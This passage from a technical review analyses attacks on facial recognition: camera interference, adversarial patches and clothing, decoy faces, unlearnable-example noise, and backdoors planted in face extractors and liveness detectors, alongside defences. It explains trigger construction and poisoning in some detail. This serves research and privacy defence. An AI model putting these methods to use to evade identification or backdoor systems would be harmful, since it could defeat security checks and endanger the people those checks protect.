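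### Electromagnetic interference with a phone camera

An attacker can use electromagnetic interference to disrupt a camera without shining light into the lens or placing anything in front of it. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, July 2026) describes an attack on an unmodified Samsung A26 phone, using a source of radio-frequency interference held very close to it. The interference makes coloured vertical lines move across the picture, apparently by disturbing the timing of the circuits that read the image off the sensor. The researchers describe the lines as subtle to a human observer.

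Fitzsimmons and Czajka displayed faces of 50 people from a public dataset on a laptop screen and filmed the screen with the phone's front camera. They recorded eight seconds per person with the interference and eight without. This kept pose and expression the same in both recordings, but how well the attack would work on a live person remains untested. The researchers expect the attack to work on other phones with similar sensors, but they tested only this model.

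They then ran the frames through seven matchers, six of them open models and one, VeriLook, a commercial product. With the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%, the false non-match rates were as follows:

| Matcher | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
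| VeriLook | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

The rise to 100% highlighted in the paper's introduction occurred only for DINOv3, and only at this threshold. At a false match rate of 5%, DINOv3's false non-match rate was 73.2%. DINOv3 is a general-purpose image model from Meta that was not built to tell faces apart, so an operator would be unlikely to use it unchanged. The small rises for VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet are hard to distinguish from noise, since the standard deviations under interference were about 20 points.

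VeriLook's result is more worrying because operators can buy the software. It failed on 11 of the 50 people, in every frame of each. This may mean the software rejected the images before comparing them, but outsiders can't inspect it to find out.

The two matchers that made no errors, buffalo_l and antelopev2, were both trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes the embeddings of different people further apart. Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend ArcFace as the best defence. GhostFaceNet also uses it, and they attribute that model's weaker result to its small size. With so few models, though, the effect of the training method is hard to separate from that of model size or training data.

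Each same-person comparison paired two frames from the same recording, whereas a real system would compare a disturbed query with a clean reference. The real false non-match rate could be higher than the measured one, because this test would miss any shift that the interference caused equally in every frame's embedding. It could also be lower, because if the interference scattered the embeddings, two disturbed frames could lie further from each other than either does from a clean photo. The threshold is also imprecise, because 50 people give only 1,225 pairs of different people, so a false match rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one pair.

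Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that disturbed faces matched other people, in 96% of cases for VGG-Face at a false match rate of 5%. But at that rate, a clean face compared with 49 strangers would match at least one of them about 92% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Much of the 96% may therefore be unrelated to the interference.

### Recording one scraping case and one camera case

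The interference acts on the sensor, but the results come from matching. The attack still targets image collection because the researchers chose settings that visibly distorted the picture, without using a face model. If they had tuned the interference to lower P's similarity to a stored reference, the attack would have targeted query matching. In the table, this attack appears beside a platform's rate limit.

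| Field | Rate limit on a social media site | Interference with a phone camera |
|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | Image collection, at the website | Image collection, through the camera's electronics |
| Target | Image collection (1): scraped photos | Image collection (1): the camera sensor |
| Action | Restrict how many pages a visitor can load | Disturb the sensor while it captures a face |
| Desired effect | The operator gets no photos of the site's users | The operator gets no usable photo |
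| Knowledge | None of the recognition model | Black-box |
| Setting | Digital | Physical |
| Targeting | Untargeted | Untargeted |
| Tested on | No recognition system | One phone model, with six open matchers and VeriLook |

In the camera case, the evidence does not match the desired effect, because the disturbed pictures remained fully usable for buffalo_l and antelopev2, at least when compared with each other. As Fitzsimmons and Czajka point out, the interference also falls outside the standard definition of a presentation attack, so a test of presentation attack detection might not cover it.

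### How far denying images protects a person

If the operator gets no image of P, P doesn't have to fool a model or know which feature extractor the operator uses, and a better extractor can't recover a face that no camera recorded. P loses this advantage if the operator gets a partial image. As matchers improve, they can use worse pictures, so a photo of a half-covered face that is useless today may be enough for a match in a few years if the operator keeps it.

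Denial also works only on images the operator doesn't have yet. P can delete every profile picture and still be in Clearview's database from an earlier scrape. The query image is then the only one P can still deny at this stage.

Photos taken by other people are harder still to control. Wenger and colleagues give the example of an employer that requires staff photos on its website. Strangers can take usable pictures too. Biometric Update reported that in 2024 two Harvard students adapted Meta's smart glasses to photograph people and run their faces through search engines, finding names, phone numbers and home addresses in under two minutes. The students wanted to draw attention to the privacy risk. Within a month, PimEyes received 53 enquiries about connecting other software to its search engine, compared with seven in the previous year.

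## Attacks on face detection and alignment

An operator who has a photo of P still has to find P's face in it. The feature extractor receives only the crop returned by the preprocessing function $G$. An attacker who knows nothing about the extractor can therefore defeat recognition by making $G$ return no crop, a badly placed crop, or a crop of somebody else.

### From photo to aligned crop

A modern face detector scores a large, fixed set of candidate boxes, called anchors, spread over the image in several sizes. RetinaFace (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses 102,300 anchors for a 640 by 640 pixel image. For a box that contains a face, the network outputs a face score between 0 and 1, a corrected position and size, and the five landmarks.

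The detector drops every box that scores below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same face, so the detector keeps the one with the highest score and removes those that overlap it heavily. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, RetinaFace found about 900 faces in a selfie of 1,151 people.

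Alignment then takes the five landmarks $l_i$ and their fixed target positions $m_i$, and looks for the scale $s$, rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\|sRl_i+t-m_i\|^2.$$

The five landmarks give ten coordinates and the fit has only four free parameters, so errors partly average out. A 10-pixel error in one landmark moves the centre of the five by only 2 pixels, but if all five are off by 10 pixels in the same direction, the whole crop shifts by 10 pixels. To measure how much better localisation helps recognition, Deng and colleagues kept the same extractor design and replaced an older detector, MTCNN, with RetinaFace for both training and testing. Accuracy in comparing frontal photos with profile photos rose from 98.37% to 99.49%.

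An attacker can make this process go wrong in four ways:

- **No face found:** every box on P's face scores below the threshold, so there is no crop.
- **False face added:** something else in the picture scores above the threshold, and the system processes it alongside P's face or instead of it.
- **Wrong crop:** the box or the landmarks are misplaced, so the extractor receives a crooked or partial face.
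- **Identity removed:** detection and alignment work normally, but the face in the picture is no longer P's.

Missing faces and unusable crops belong to Wenger and colleagues' subtype 2a, and removed identity belongs to 2b. Wenger and colleagues don't discuss added faces. A meaningless decoy that displaces P's face would fit 2a, while a printed photo of person Q fits the wording of 2b, because $G$ returns a usable face that isn't P's.

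### Hiding a face from the detector

To hide a face, the attacker has to lower the highest score among all the boxes on it. If $A$ is the set of those boxes and $s_i$ is the score of box $i$, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{i\in A}\ s_i(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. The attack succeeds if the highest score ends up below the detector's threshold.

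An invented example shows why the maximum matters. Three boxes cover P's face, and the threshold is 0.5. The network's raw outputs are 3, 2 and 1, which the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into scores of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73. A perturbation aimed only at the best box lowers its raw output by 1 for each brightness level that the pixels may change, but the other two by only 0.2 each. A perturbation aimed at all three lowers them by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 per level.

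| Perturbation | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | Face found |
| Aimed at box 1 | 4 levels | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.55 | Face found, using box 2 |
| Aimed at all boxes | 3 levels | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.31 | Face found |
| Aimed at all boxes | 4 levels | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.20 | No face found |

In the second row, the detector falls back on a box that it would otherwise have removed as a duplicate. The success in the last row is also fragile, because an operator could recover the face by lowering the threshold to 0.4, though this would cause more false detections elsewhere.

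### CV Dazzle

The best-known attempt to hide a face from a detector is a 2010 master's project, described in Harvey's *CV Dazzle*, that used make-up and hairstyles against Viola-Jones, then the standard detector. Viola-Jones compares light and dark areas of an image, such as the eyes and the bridge of the nose, in 20 to 25 successive stages. Harvey's designs reversed or broke up those areas. Harvey tested five looks against four versions of the detector, and the looks blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. The photos resembled passport pictures in pose and lighting, and Harvey warns that other lighting would change the results.

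These five looks are now obsolete. Harvey has advised against using them since 2016 because face recognition systems have moved to neural networks. In 2020, Harvey published two new looks designed to break face recognition based on neural networks, but the published results cover only the first five.

Outside tests gave similar results, though they used only a few examples. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016), in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, uploaded pictures to Facebook and recorded whether it found the faces. Facebook found one face in Dazzle-style make-up and another behind a visor fitted with infrared lamps, although both methods sometimes prevented detection. Noever and McKee (2024), in *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, tested a set of well-known disguises, including CV Dazzle, on the commercial service BetaFaceAPI, which detected a face in all of them.

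Noever and McKee also propose subtler make-up around the brow, nose and jaw. They tested it mostly on Viola-Jones-type detectors, which they acknowledge are outdated, and the face in their main example came from an image generator. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the make-up would work on a real person against RetinaFace.

Wilber and colleagues explain why detection is worth attacking even when recognition would fail. If Facebook found a face but couldn't identify it, it could ask the uploader's friends to name the person. It generally made no such request if it detected no face. The researchers also tried simple image filters on 100 celebrity photos. At the strongest settings, Facebook still found 94% of faces after darkening, but only 22% with random noise added and 2% with a white bar added.

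### Perturbations and patches against neural detectors

*Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses faint perturbations to disrupt neural face detectors. The perturbations are meant to stop people from making deepfakes, since face-swapping software also needs cropped faces. A later paper, also called *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024), develops the idea into a method called FacePoison and tests it on five detectors.

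FacePoison disturbs the intermediate features of the network underlying a face detector, concentrating on those that matter most to the network's output, rather than lowering the face scores directly. Detectors differ in how they compute their final scores, but most build on one of a few standard networks, so Zhu and colleagues expect this perturbation to transfer better to a detector that the attacker hasn't seen. For video, they compute the perturbation for one frame and move it along with the image in neighbouring frames, which avoids much of the computation.

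A patch is a visible pattern confined to one area, where the attacker can change the pixels by any amount. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) optimised a single patch to work on any face. They pasted it digitally onto the upper part of each face, covering a quarter of the face box. On the easiest part of a standard test set, the share of faces their detector found fell from 73.4% to 2.7%. A patch of random noise in the same place reduced it to 54.9%, so covering the forehead explains some of the effect, but not most of it.

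The optimised patches came to look like faces, even when the researchers started from a picture of a lemon or a parachute. The detector reported the patch as a face while missing the real one. Yang and colleagues then changed the objective to lower the detector's score for the patch as well. This removed nearly all the false faces, but the detector now found 20.6% of the real ones.

Both figures depend on an unusually strict threshold of 0.99. A real face that scored 0.9 under the patch counted as hidden, although a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still detect it. The results on transfer between detectors also need careful interpretation. A patch optimised on the detector RetinaNet left 28.7% of the easy faces detectable by the researchers' own detector, while one optimised on Faster R-CNN left only 3.8%. But the researchers' version of Faster R-CNN used that same detector to propose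 its candidate boxes, so the two detectors were closely related.

Patches can also work in front of a camera. In *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (2019), Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues defeated MTCNN with patterns printed on an ordinary black-and-white printer and attached to a medical mask or directly to the face.

Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, digitally filled the background behind a person with a repeating pattern, without altering the face. The pattern raises the scores of boxes that only partly overlap the face, so that the detector selects a misplaced box. With the pattern added, the detector S3FD correctly located 1,967 of 3,000 faces in indoor footage with many small faces. The attack made almost no difference on press-conference videos with large faces,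 where S3FD located 3,227 of 3,315. The pattern probably affects the detection of large faces less because the detector can use the face's own pixels.

A location counts as correct here if its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the original box. Some of the "missed" faces may therefore have had a shifted box that still contained enough of the face to recognise. Even a crop that looks fine can weaken an attack on a later stage. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reports that perturbations aimed at the extractor are less effective when the operator uses a different detector.

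### Clothing that hides people from person detectors

Wenger and colleagues list two adversarial T-shirts under 2a. Both were tested on YOLOv2 as a person detector, which draws a box around the whole body. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the shirts hid its wearer from YOLOv2 57% of the time in physical tests.

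That result doesn't show that a face detector would fail. The pattern is on the chest, while a face detector scores boxes around the head and can find a face without finding a body. The shirt would protect its wearer only if the operator first detected people and then searched for faces only within those detections. Some video systems may work this way, but a test on YOLOv2 alone can't show that they do. The record for such a shirt should list the person detector as the target and the effect on face recognition as undetermined.

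The older patterns also work poorly against newer person detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested several patches optimised on YOLOv2 against later versions of YOLO. With the older patches, including a T-shirt design, the detectors still found more than 95% of people. The paper's own method reduced the share to 64% on YOLOv8n and 67% on YOLOv10n. Clothing attacks can also become less effective when the wearer changes. In *UV-Attack* (2025), success fell by 20% to 35% when a pattern optimised on one person was tested on another, probably because of differences in body shape and movement.

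### Adding a face

False-face attacks began with older detectors. McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, made images that Viola-Jones classified as faces but no human would, and some still worked after being printed and photographed. Harvey's *HyperFace* describes a textile covered with such patterns. If a system processes only the face with the highest score, it can process a higher-scoring decoy instead of the real face. The published pattern works only on Viola-Jones, and Harvey no longer considers it useful as camouflage.

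An ordinary picture of a face needs no such trick. Ibsen and colleagues studied T-shirts printed with realistic synthetic faces, worn by people trying to pass as someone else. Their database holds 1,608 presentations of 100 shirts by eight people, in eight poses or situations. They ran three detectors, dlib, MTCNN and RetinaFace, and counted how often each found the printed face and the wearer's own. The averages for four of the situations were as follows:

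| Situation | Wearer's face found | Printed face found |
|---|---|---|
| Looking straight ahead | 100% | 100% |
| Wearing a medical mask | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Looking down | 96.2% | 100% |
| Covering the face with the hands | 7.6% | 99.2% |

The detectors were correct to find a face on the shirt, since it does show one, but they usually find the wearer's face too, which is a problem for the attacker. When the wearer looked straight ahead, MTCNN and RetinaFace gave the two faces almost the same average score, so the outcome would depend on how the system chooses between them. Covering the face with the hands avoids this problem but would look odd to a border guard.

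Once the system compares the printed face, the attack almost always works. Ibsen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two recognition systems accepted about 99% of attempts when the attacker knew the reference photo. This figure measures matching after the system has been diverted to the printed face, so a record shouldn't list it as the success rate of walking up to a camera in the shirt.

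### Removing the identity

Generative anonymisation replaces P's face with an artificial one and keeps the rest of the picture. Many of the tools that Wenger and colleagues describe use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce realistic images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. These tools convert the face into numbers that describe its appearance, change those that carry identity and generate a new face from the result. Newer tools use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step.

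Wei and colleagues describe the design problem as a weighted sum. Leaving out an optional term for tools that let an authorised person restore the original face, it is

$$\max\ \lambda_p\mathcal{P}+\lambda_u\mathcal{U}+\lambda_q\mathcal{Q},$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ measures privacy, $\mathcal{U}$ measures how well the image still serves its purpose, $\mathcal{Q}$ measures visual quality and the weights $\lambda$ set their importance. A tool might preserve expression, pose and approximate age while moving the embedding as far from P's as possible. These aims conflict because the same features carry both kinds of information. The shape of the jaw, for example, helps to identify P but also indicates age and sex.

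An older method, k-Same, replaces each of $k$ similar faces with their average, so a matcher working only from images of those people can identify the right one at most $1/k$ of the time (20% for $k=5$). A larger $k$ gives more privacy but a more generic face, and the limit no longer holds if the operator has other information, such as who was in the room.

The main drawback for P is the loss of likeness. Wenger and colleagues found that the tools of their time often changed the shape of the face, skin tone and hair colour, which made the pictures poor for sharing or keeping as memories. Better generators can make the new face more convincing without making it look like P. Wei and colleagues define success as hiding the person from human observers as well as from software. This suits footage of strangers in a street, where nobody needs to recognise them, but defeats the purpose of a profile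 picture. One could dispute whether anonymisation belongs under preprocessing.

### Defences and the attackers' answers

An operator can use a patch detector, which looks for unusual regions and masks them before face detection, or a denoising filter, which is meant to smooth the patch's pattern away. Wei and colleagues note that a denoiser may remove a patch as noise. Wenger and colleagues found several published defences against patches, but researchers had tested only one on physical patches.

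To detect printed faces, Ibsen and colleagues check the position of the face relative to the body. Their method runs a person detector and measures the vertical distance between the top of the person and the top of the lowest face, which is large when a face is at chest height. This separated all 1,608 attacks from 152 genuine presentations. The best of five earlier detection methods had an error rate of about 12.5%. Most face-spoofing detectors examine only the cropped face, where a printed face looks largely normal.

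The method assumes only one person is in view, which is reasonable in a border gate but not in a crowd. It also gives no score if the person detector finds nobody. An attacker might therefore combine a printed face with a pattern that hides the body from the detector, unless the operator treats a face without a detected person as suspicious. Holding the shirt up in front of the real face would also defeat the distance check. Ibsen and colleagues suggest combining the check with conventional spoofing detection for that case.

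Faces are harder to hide from a system that runs several detectors and accepts a face found by any of them. If an attack hid a face from each of three detectors 80% of the time, and the failures were independent, the face would escape all three only 51% of the time. The same attack can affect some detectors much more than others. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), printed-style patterns lowered a standard accuracy score for person detection by an average of 0.37 across several versions of YOLO, but by only 0.18 on YOLOv9e.

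However, detectors rarely fail independently. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) found that digital images made to fool one general object detector also fooled three others 74% to 84% of the time. Attackers can make shared failures more likely by optimising against several detectors at once, as *UV-Attack* did, or by attacking the networks that detectors share, as FacePoison does. Extra detectors also add computing time and false face detections.

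Defenders can also retrain the detector on attack images. *UV-Attack* was less effective against RobustDet, a detector hardened in this way. Attackers usually respond by optimising a new pattern against the retrained model, if they can get a copy or a close substitute. Noever and McKee suggest generating endless random variations of make-up so that no training set could cover them all, but they didn't test this against a retrained detector.

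The operator also has more time than the attacker and can run a newer detector on a stored photo years later or have an employee draw the box around the face by hand.

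## Attacks on the training of the feature extractor

Once an operator has cropped P's face, the photo can help train a feature extractor, the network $f$. An attacker at this stage changes what $f$ learns from such photos. Two of the methods below try to make $f$ useless, and the third plants a backdoor in an $f$ that otherwise works well.

### How an extractor learns to separate faces

Training starts from a large set of face photos labelled by identity. *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) explains ArcFace, a common training method. ArcFace assigns each person in the training set a direction in the embedding space, called a class centre. Training adjusts the network and the centres together until each photo's embedding is close to the centre of the person shown and far from the other centres.

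The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a photo of P at angle $\theta_P$ from P's centre and $\theta_j$ from the centre of person $j$, it is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_P+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_P+m)}+\sum_{j\neq P}e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

where $s$ is a scale factor and the margin $m$ makes the photo count as further from P's centre than it is. Suppose a photo lies 30 degrees from P's centre and 60 degrees from Q's, and there is nobody else. With $s=64$ and no margin, the loss is less than a billionth, so training would leave the photo where it is. A margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, raises the loss to 0.24, and training keeps pulling the photo towards P.

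Developers then discard the class centres and keep only $f$, because most of the people an operator wants to recognise were never in the training set. The network therefore has to learn to tell faces apart in general, despite changes in pose, age and lighting. That requires training on many people, with many photos of each. Wenger and colleagues say it usually takes millions of labelled images. VGGFace, a research dataset, has 2.6 million photos of 2,622 people, and CASIA-WebFace has about 500,000 photos of 10,575 people.

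### How little one person contributes

CASIA-WebFace averages about 50 photos per person, or about 0.01% of the dataset. In a training set of ten million images, 50 photos would make up 0.0005%. To alter half of the larger set, 100,000 people would each have to contribute 50 altered photos.

Even a large group can't make the operator use those photos. Wenger and colleagues point out that an operator who discovers the corruption can discard the dataset and train on another. A photo that P posts today also has no effect on a licensed extractor that finished training last year.

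### Unlearnable examples

In 2021 Huang and colleagues proposed adding faint noise to photos so that a network gains nothing from training on them. They called the results unlearnable examples. To compute the noise, the attacker trains a stand-in network with weights $\theta$ and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

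where $y$ is the label of photo $x$, $\delta$ is the noise, $\varepsilon$ limits its size and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training photos. The inner minimisation looks for noise that lowers the loss, and the outer one trains the stand-in on the noisy photos. The attacker alternates between them until the stand-in classifies nearly all the noisy photos correctly. The noise can differ from photo to photo, or all photos of one person can share the same pattern.

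The noise here lowers the loss, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation against a classifier raises it. A network learns by changing its weights to reduce the loss, so when the loss is already close to zero, as in the example without a margin, the weights barely change. If the noise alone makes the loss this low, the network learns little about the shape of P's jaw or eyes, and it fails on a clean photo of P, which lacks the noise.

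Huang and colleagues tested this on faces by protecting 50 people in WebFace. Accuracy on the protected people fell to 16%, compared with 86% for everyone else. Wenger and colleagues misquote this result, reporting that such noise can reduce accuracy on specific classes "by 16%", which greatly understates the effect.

That experiment measured how well a network could name people from its own training set, which an extractor doesn't have to do. The extractor would still learn to tell faces apart from photos of the other 10,000 or so people in WebFace, and the operator could then enrol P from one clean reference photo. The result is therefore good evidence that the noise stops a network from learning particular people, but weak evidence that those people would escape recognition.

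### Adversarial shortcuts

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) offers another explanation of why the noise works. It found that even a simple linear model could sort the altered images by their noise, and that deep networks were very vulnerable to artificial patterns designed to be sortable in the same way. On this account, the network does learn from the noisy photos, but it learns to classify them by the noise instead of the face.

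Evtimov and colleagues created such patterns deliberately in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021). A shortcut might be a small mark whose colour or position depends on the label, so a network can find the right answer without examining the rest of the picture. In *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022), for example, coloured dots in the training images reduced accuracy from 75% to 28.5% on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images of animals and vehicles. Evtimov and colleagues also tested general image classification, and mentioned facial recognition only as future work. A record of their method should say so, although Wenger and colleagues list it among the tools against facial recognition.

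According to Wenger and colleagues, shortcuts work when the attacker can alter the entire training set. They work much less well when the attacker controls only part of it, because the shortcut doesn't help with unmarked photos. If a tenth of P's photos have no mark, the network can reduce its loss on them only by learning P's face. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that some earlier unlearnable images improved accuracy when mixed with clean ones, since they acted as extra training data. The method it proposes lowered accuracy at every mixing ratio tested, though again on general images.

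An operator can also remove the shortcut. *Localized Shortcut Removal* added a component that learns to erase suspicious marks during training, which almost entirely undid the damage from visible shortcuts.

### Whether the noise survives other ways of training

The attacker's noise may fail if the operator trains the network differently than the attacker assumed. In adversarial training, the operator perturbs each image to raise its loss before the network learns from it. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) found that adversarial training breaks the protection provided by Huang and colleagues' noise. It proposed adding a third nested step to the noise computation to keep the loss low even after the worst perturbation the operator might add.

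Contrastive learning avoids labels by teaching a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that contrastive learning extracts useful features from images protected with the original noise. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports that existing protection methods also fail when one network is trained for several tasks, perhaps because a pattern that reveals the answer to one task helps little with the others.

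Pretraining probably matters most in practice, since few operators train a network from scratch. They can fine-tune a pretrained network on their own photos, often with the weights of the early layers frozen. Such a network already responds to real visual features, and its frozen layers can't adapt to the noise. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found unlearnable examples vulnerable to pretraining and proposed BAIT, which accounts for a pretrained network when computing the noise. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) examined the same weakness with different numbers of frozen layers.

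BAIT's tests used pictures of objects, house numbers and flowers. Protecting faces is harder because the operator detects, aligns and resizes them before training, which can distort the noise. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) addresses protection that must survive this step.

### How a trigger comes to stand for a person

A backdoor requires far fewer images but more access. Unnervik describes three people who could plant one: someone who supplies training images, someone who runs the training, and someone who distributes the finished model. Licensing an extractor protects an operator from poisoned images among its own photos but exposes it to all three on the vendor's side.

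Suppose an attacker wants P to pass as Q whenever P wears a certain trigger. The attacker copies P's training photos, adds the trigger to each copy and labels the copies "Q". For a digital trigger $T$, the altered photo is

$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot T,$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 where the trigger covers the photo and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The original photos keep the label "P". Training now pulls P's clean photos towards P's centre and the altered copies towards Q's. Only the trigger separates the two groups, so the network learns to react to it. The developer later discards the centres, but the reaction remains in the weights of $f$. In one of Unnervik's models, P's embeddings moved from their own cluster to the edge of Q's when the trigger was present.

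Unnervik trained 240 extractors this way on CASIA-WebFace, one for every ordered pair among 16 people, using a checkerboard digitally placed on the cheek as the trigger. He counted a backdoor as successful only if the model scored at least 80% on each of four measures: overall accuracy, recognition of P without the trigger, recognition of Q, and acceptance of P with the trigger as Q. About 39% of the models passed. Overall accuracy alone would have missed some failures, because a network can stop recognizing Q entirely and still lose only one of 10,575 identities.

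Most earlier papers reported that more than 90% of triggered photos fooled the network. That figure is a share of photos, whereas Unnervik's is a share of models, so the two are not directly comparable. The earlier papers also mostly tested networks that choose from a fixed list of people, which Unnervik found much easier to train. The choice of trigger also mattered. A picture of a flower tattoo worked in all seven attempts and a small eyebrow patch in none of three, though these numbers are too small to generalize from.

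*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes changes that an attacker can make directly to a network's weights so that it errs only on chosen people. Suppose $u$ is the average direction of the embeddings of a chosen person, P, and the edited last layer removes the part of every embedding that lies along $u$. If two photos of P each have a similarity of 0.8 to $u$ and nothing else in common, their similarity to each other falls from 0.64 to 0. Most other people's embeddings hardly change because they are nearly perpendicular to $u$. The attack needs no separate trigger because P's face serves as one.

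Backdoors belong under stage 3 because the attacker alters the feature extractor $f$. But they don't make it less accurate, which is the effect Wenger and colleagues list for this stage, and they usually break the assumption that the attacker has no special access.

### Make-up and expressions as triggers

A checkerboard on the cheek would attract attention at a border gate. *FaceHack* (2020) instead used facial expressions and attributes, some added with photo filters and some natural. It concluded that both kinds had high success rates and evaded the defences it tested. In Unnervik's summary of the results, however, filters worked more than 90% of the time, while the success rate of natural expressions ranged from 20% to 90%.

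Make-up can also act as a backdoor trigger. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, describe MakeupAttack, which adds subtle lipstick, eyeliner or blush to the training photos so that the same make-up later activates the backdoor. A person inspecting the photos would see nothing unusual, and a detector for masks and printed photos is not designed to flag make-up. However, the trigger might not work after a real camera and the rest of the system have processed it.

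*FIDA* (2026) uses natural facial features as triggers for encoders that learn from unlabelled faces, and is designed to hide the backdoor from defences. STRIP, an older defence, disturbs an input at random and treats an unusually steady output as a sign of a trigger. FIDA trains the encoder to make triggered features more sensitive to disturbance, which should weaken that sign. It evaded several of the defences tested, but the tests used only digital triggers. Tests with make-up and accessories are planned as future work.

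### Poisoning a spoof detector

An attacker can also poison the training images of the model that checks whether a face is live. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) chose one spoofed image, a face shown on a screen, as the trigger. They embedded its features almost invisibly in photos of live faces, then replaced some of the live photos in the training set with these altered ones. The labels were correct, since the photos showed live faces, but the detector learned to associate the hidden features with "live".

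| Detector and test | Injection rate | Average error before | Average error after | Trigger accepted as live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, unfamiliar type of spoof | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| PatchNet, varied poses and expressions | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| PatchNet, unfamiliar camera | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues say that the average error stayed almost unchanged while the attack on STDN reached a success rate of nearly 100%. But in their summary of the results, the error rose by about half, which an operator might well notice. The PatchNet result is more worrying in this respect. However, all three attacks depended on injection rates of at least 50%, which an outsider who contributes a few photos could not reach.

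Planting a backdoor is much easier when the attacker can change the training labels. Unnervik backdoored a liveness detector that examines the depth of a face, using a small paper cube as the trigger and labelling spoofs that carried it as live. The poisoned samples amounted to 7.63% of the clean training data, yet 90% of the triggered spoofs passed and accuracy on clean data stayed above 99%. Like other attacks on a liveness check, these have a target but no stage number in this classification.

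### Finding poisoned images and backdoored models

An operator who has the training images can search them for triggers. Wahida and colleagues showed each image to five commercial AI models that can describe pictures, and flagged it if at least three reported something suspicious. In two samples of 100 face photos, this method caught all 27 poisoned photos but also flagged 5 of the 90 clean photos in one sample and 1 of the 83 in the other. The prompt mentioned stickers, lipstick and blush, which gave the models a strong hint about what to look for.

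Those samples contained a far higher proportion of poisoned photos than a real training set is likely to. Suppose 100 of a million photos are poisoned and the vote wrongly flags 1.2% of the clean ones, the lower of the two rates. The vote would flag about 12,000 clean photos along with the 100 poisoned ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged photos would be poisoned. The search would also take five million queries.

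Wahida and colleagues then "corrected" the flagged photos by perturbing them until a classifier gave the right name, and reported 100% success. But the method needs the person's true identity, which a system doesn't know when it receives a query, and a classifier trained only on clean photos, which an operator worried about poison may not have. For one of the datasets, the method could change each pixel by up to two thirds of its full range. A perturbation that large could probably make the classifier give almost any name, so the success rate doesn't show that the trigger is gone.

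An operator who receives only a finished model has to examine the model itself. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tested a method for finding natural triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, in a compromised network. The true trigger was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

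Searching for the people involved is harder. A training set with 10,000 identities has about 100 million possible pairs of impostor and victim. Unnervik estimates that checking each pair would take roughly as much computation as training the network. Many methods of this kind also need the classification layer, which developers remove from an extractor before distributing it.

Unnervik instead proposes running two extractors side by side. A small translation layer converts one extractor's embeddings into the other's embedding space, and the operator compares the two results for each query. A trigger that affects only one extractor causes a mismatch. The method needs neither the training data nor the identity of the victim, but it could miss an attack if both suppliers trained on the same poisoned dataset, because their extractors could produce the same false match.

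## Attacks on the reference database

An operator that licenses a finished feature extractor still needs reference photos of the people it wants to recognise. Attacks on the reference database corrupt what the operator stores, so that clean photos of person P later fail to match. Most of these attacks use cloaking, in which P adds a faint perturbation to each photo before posting it. The operator then scrapes the altered photo, and the extractor turns it into a misleading embedding.

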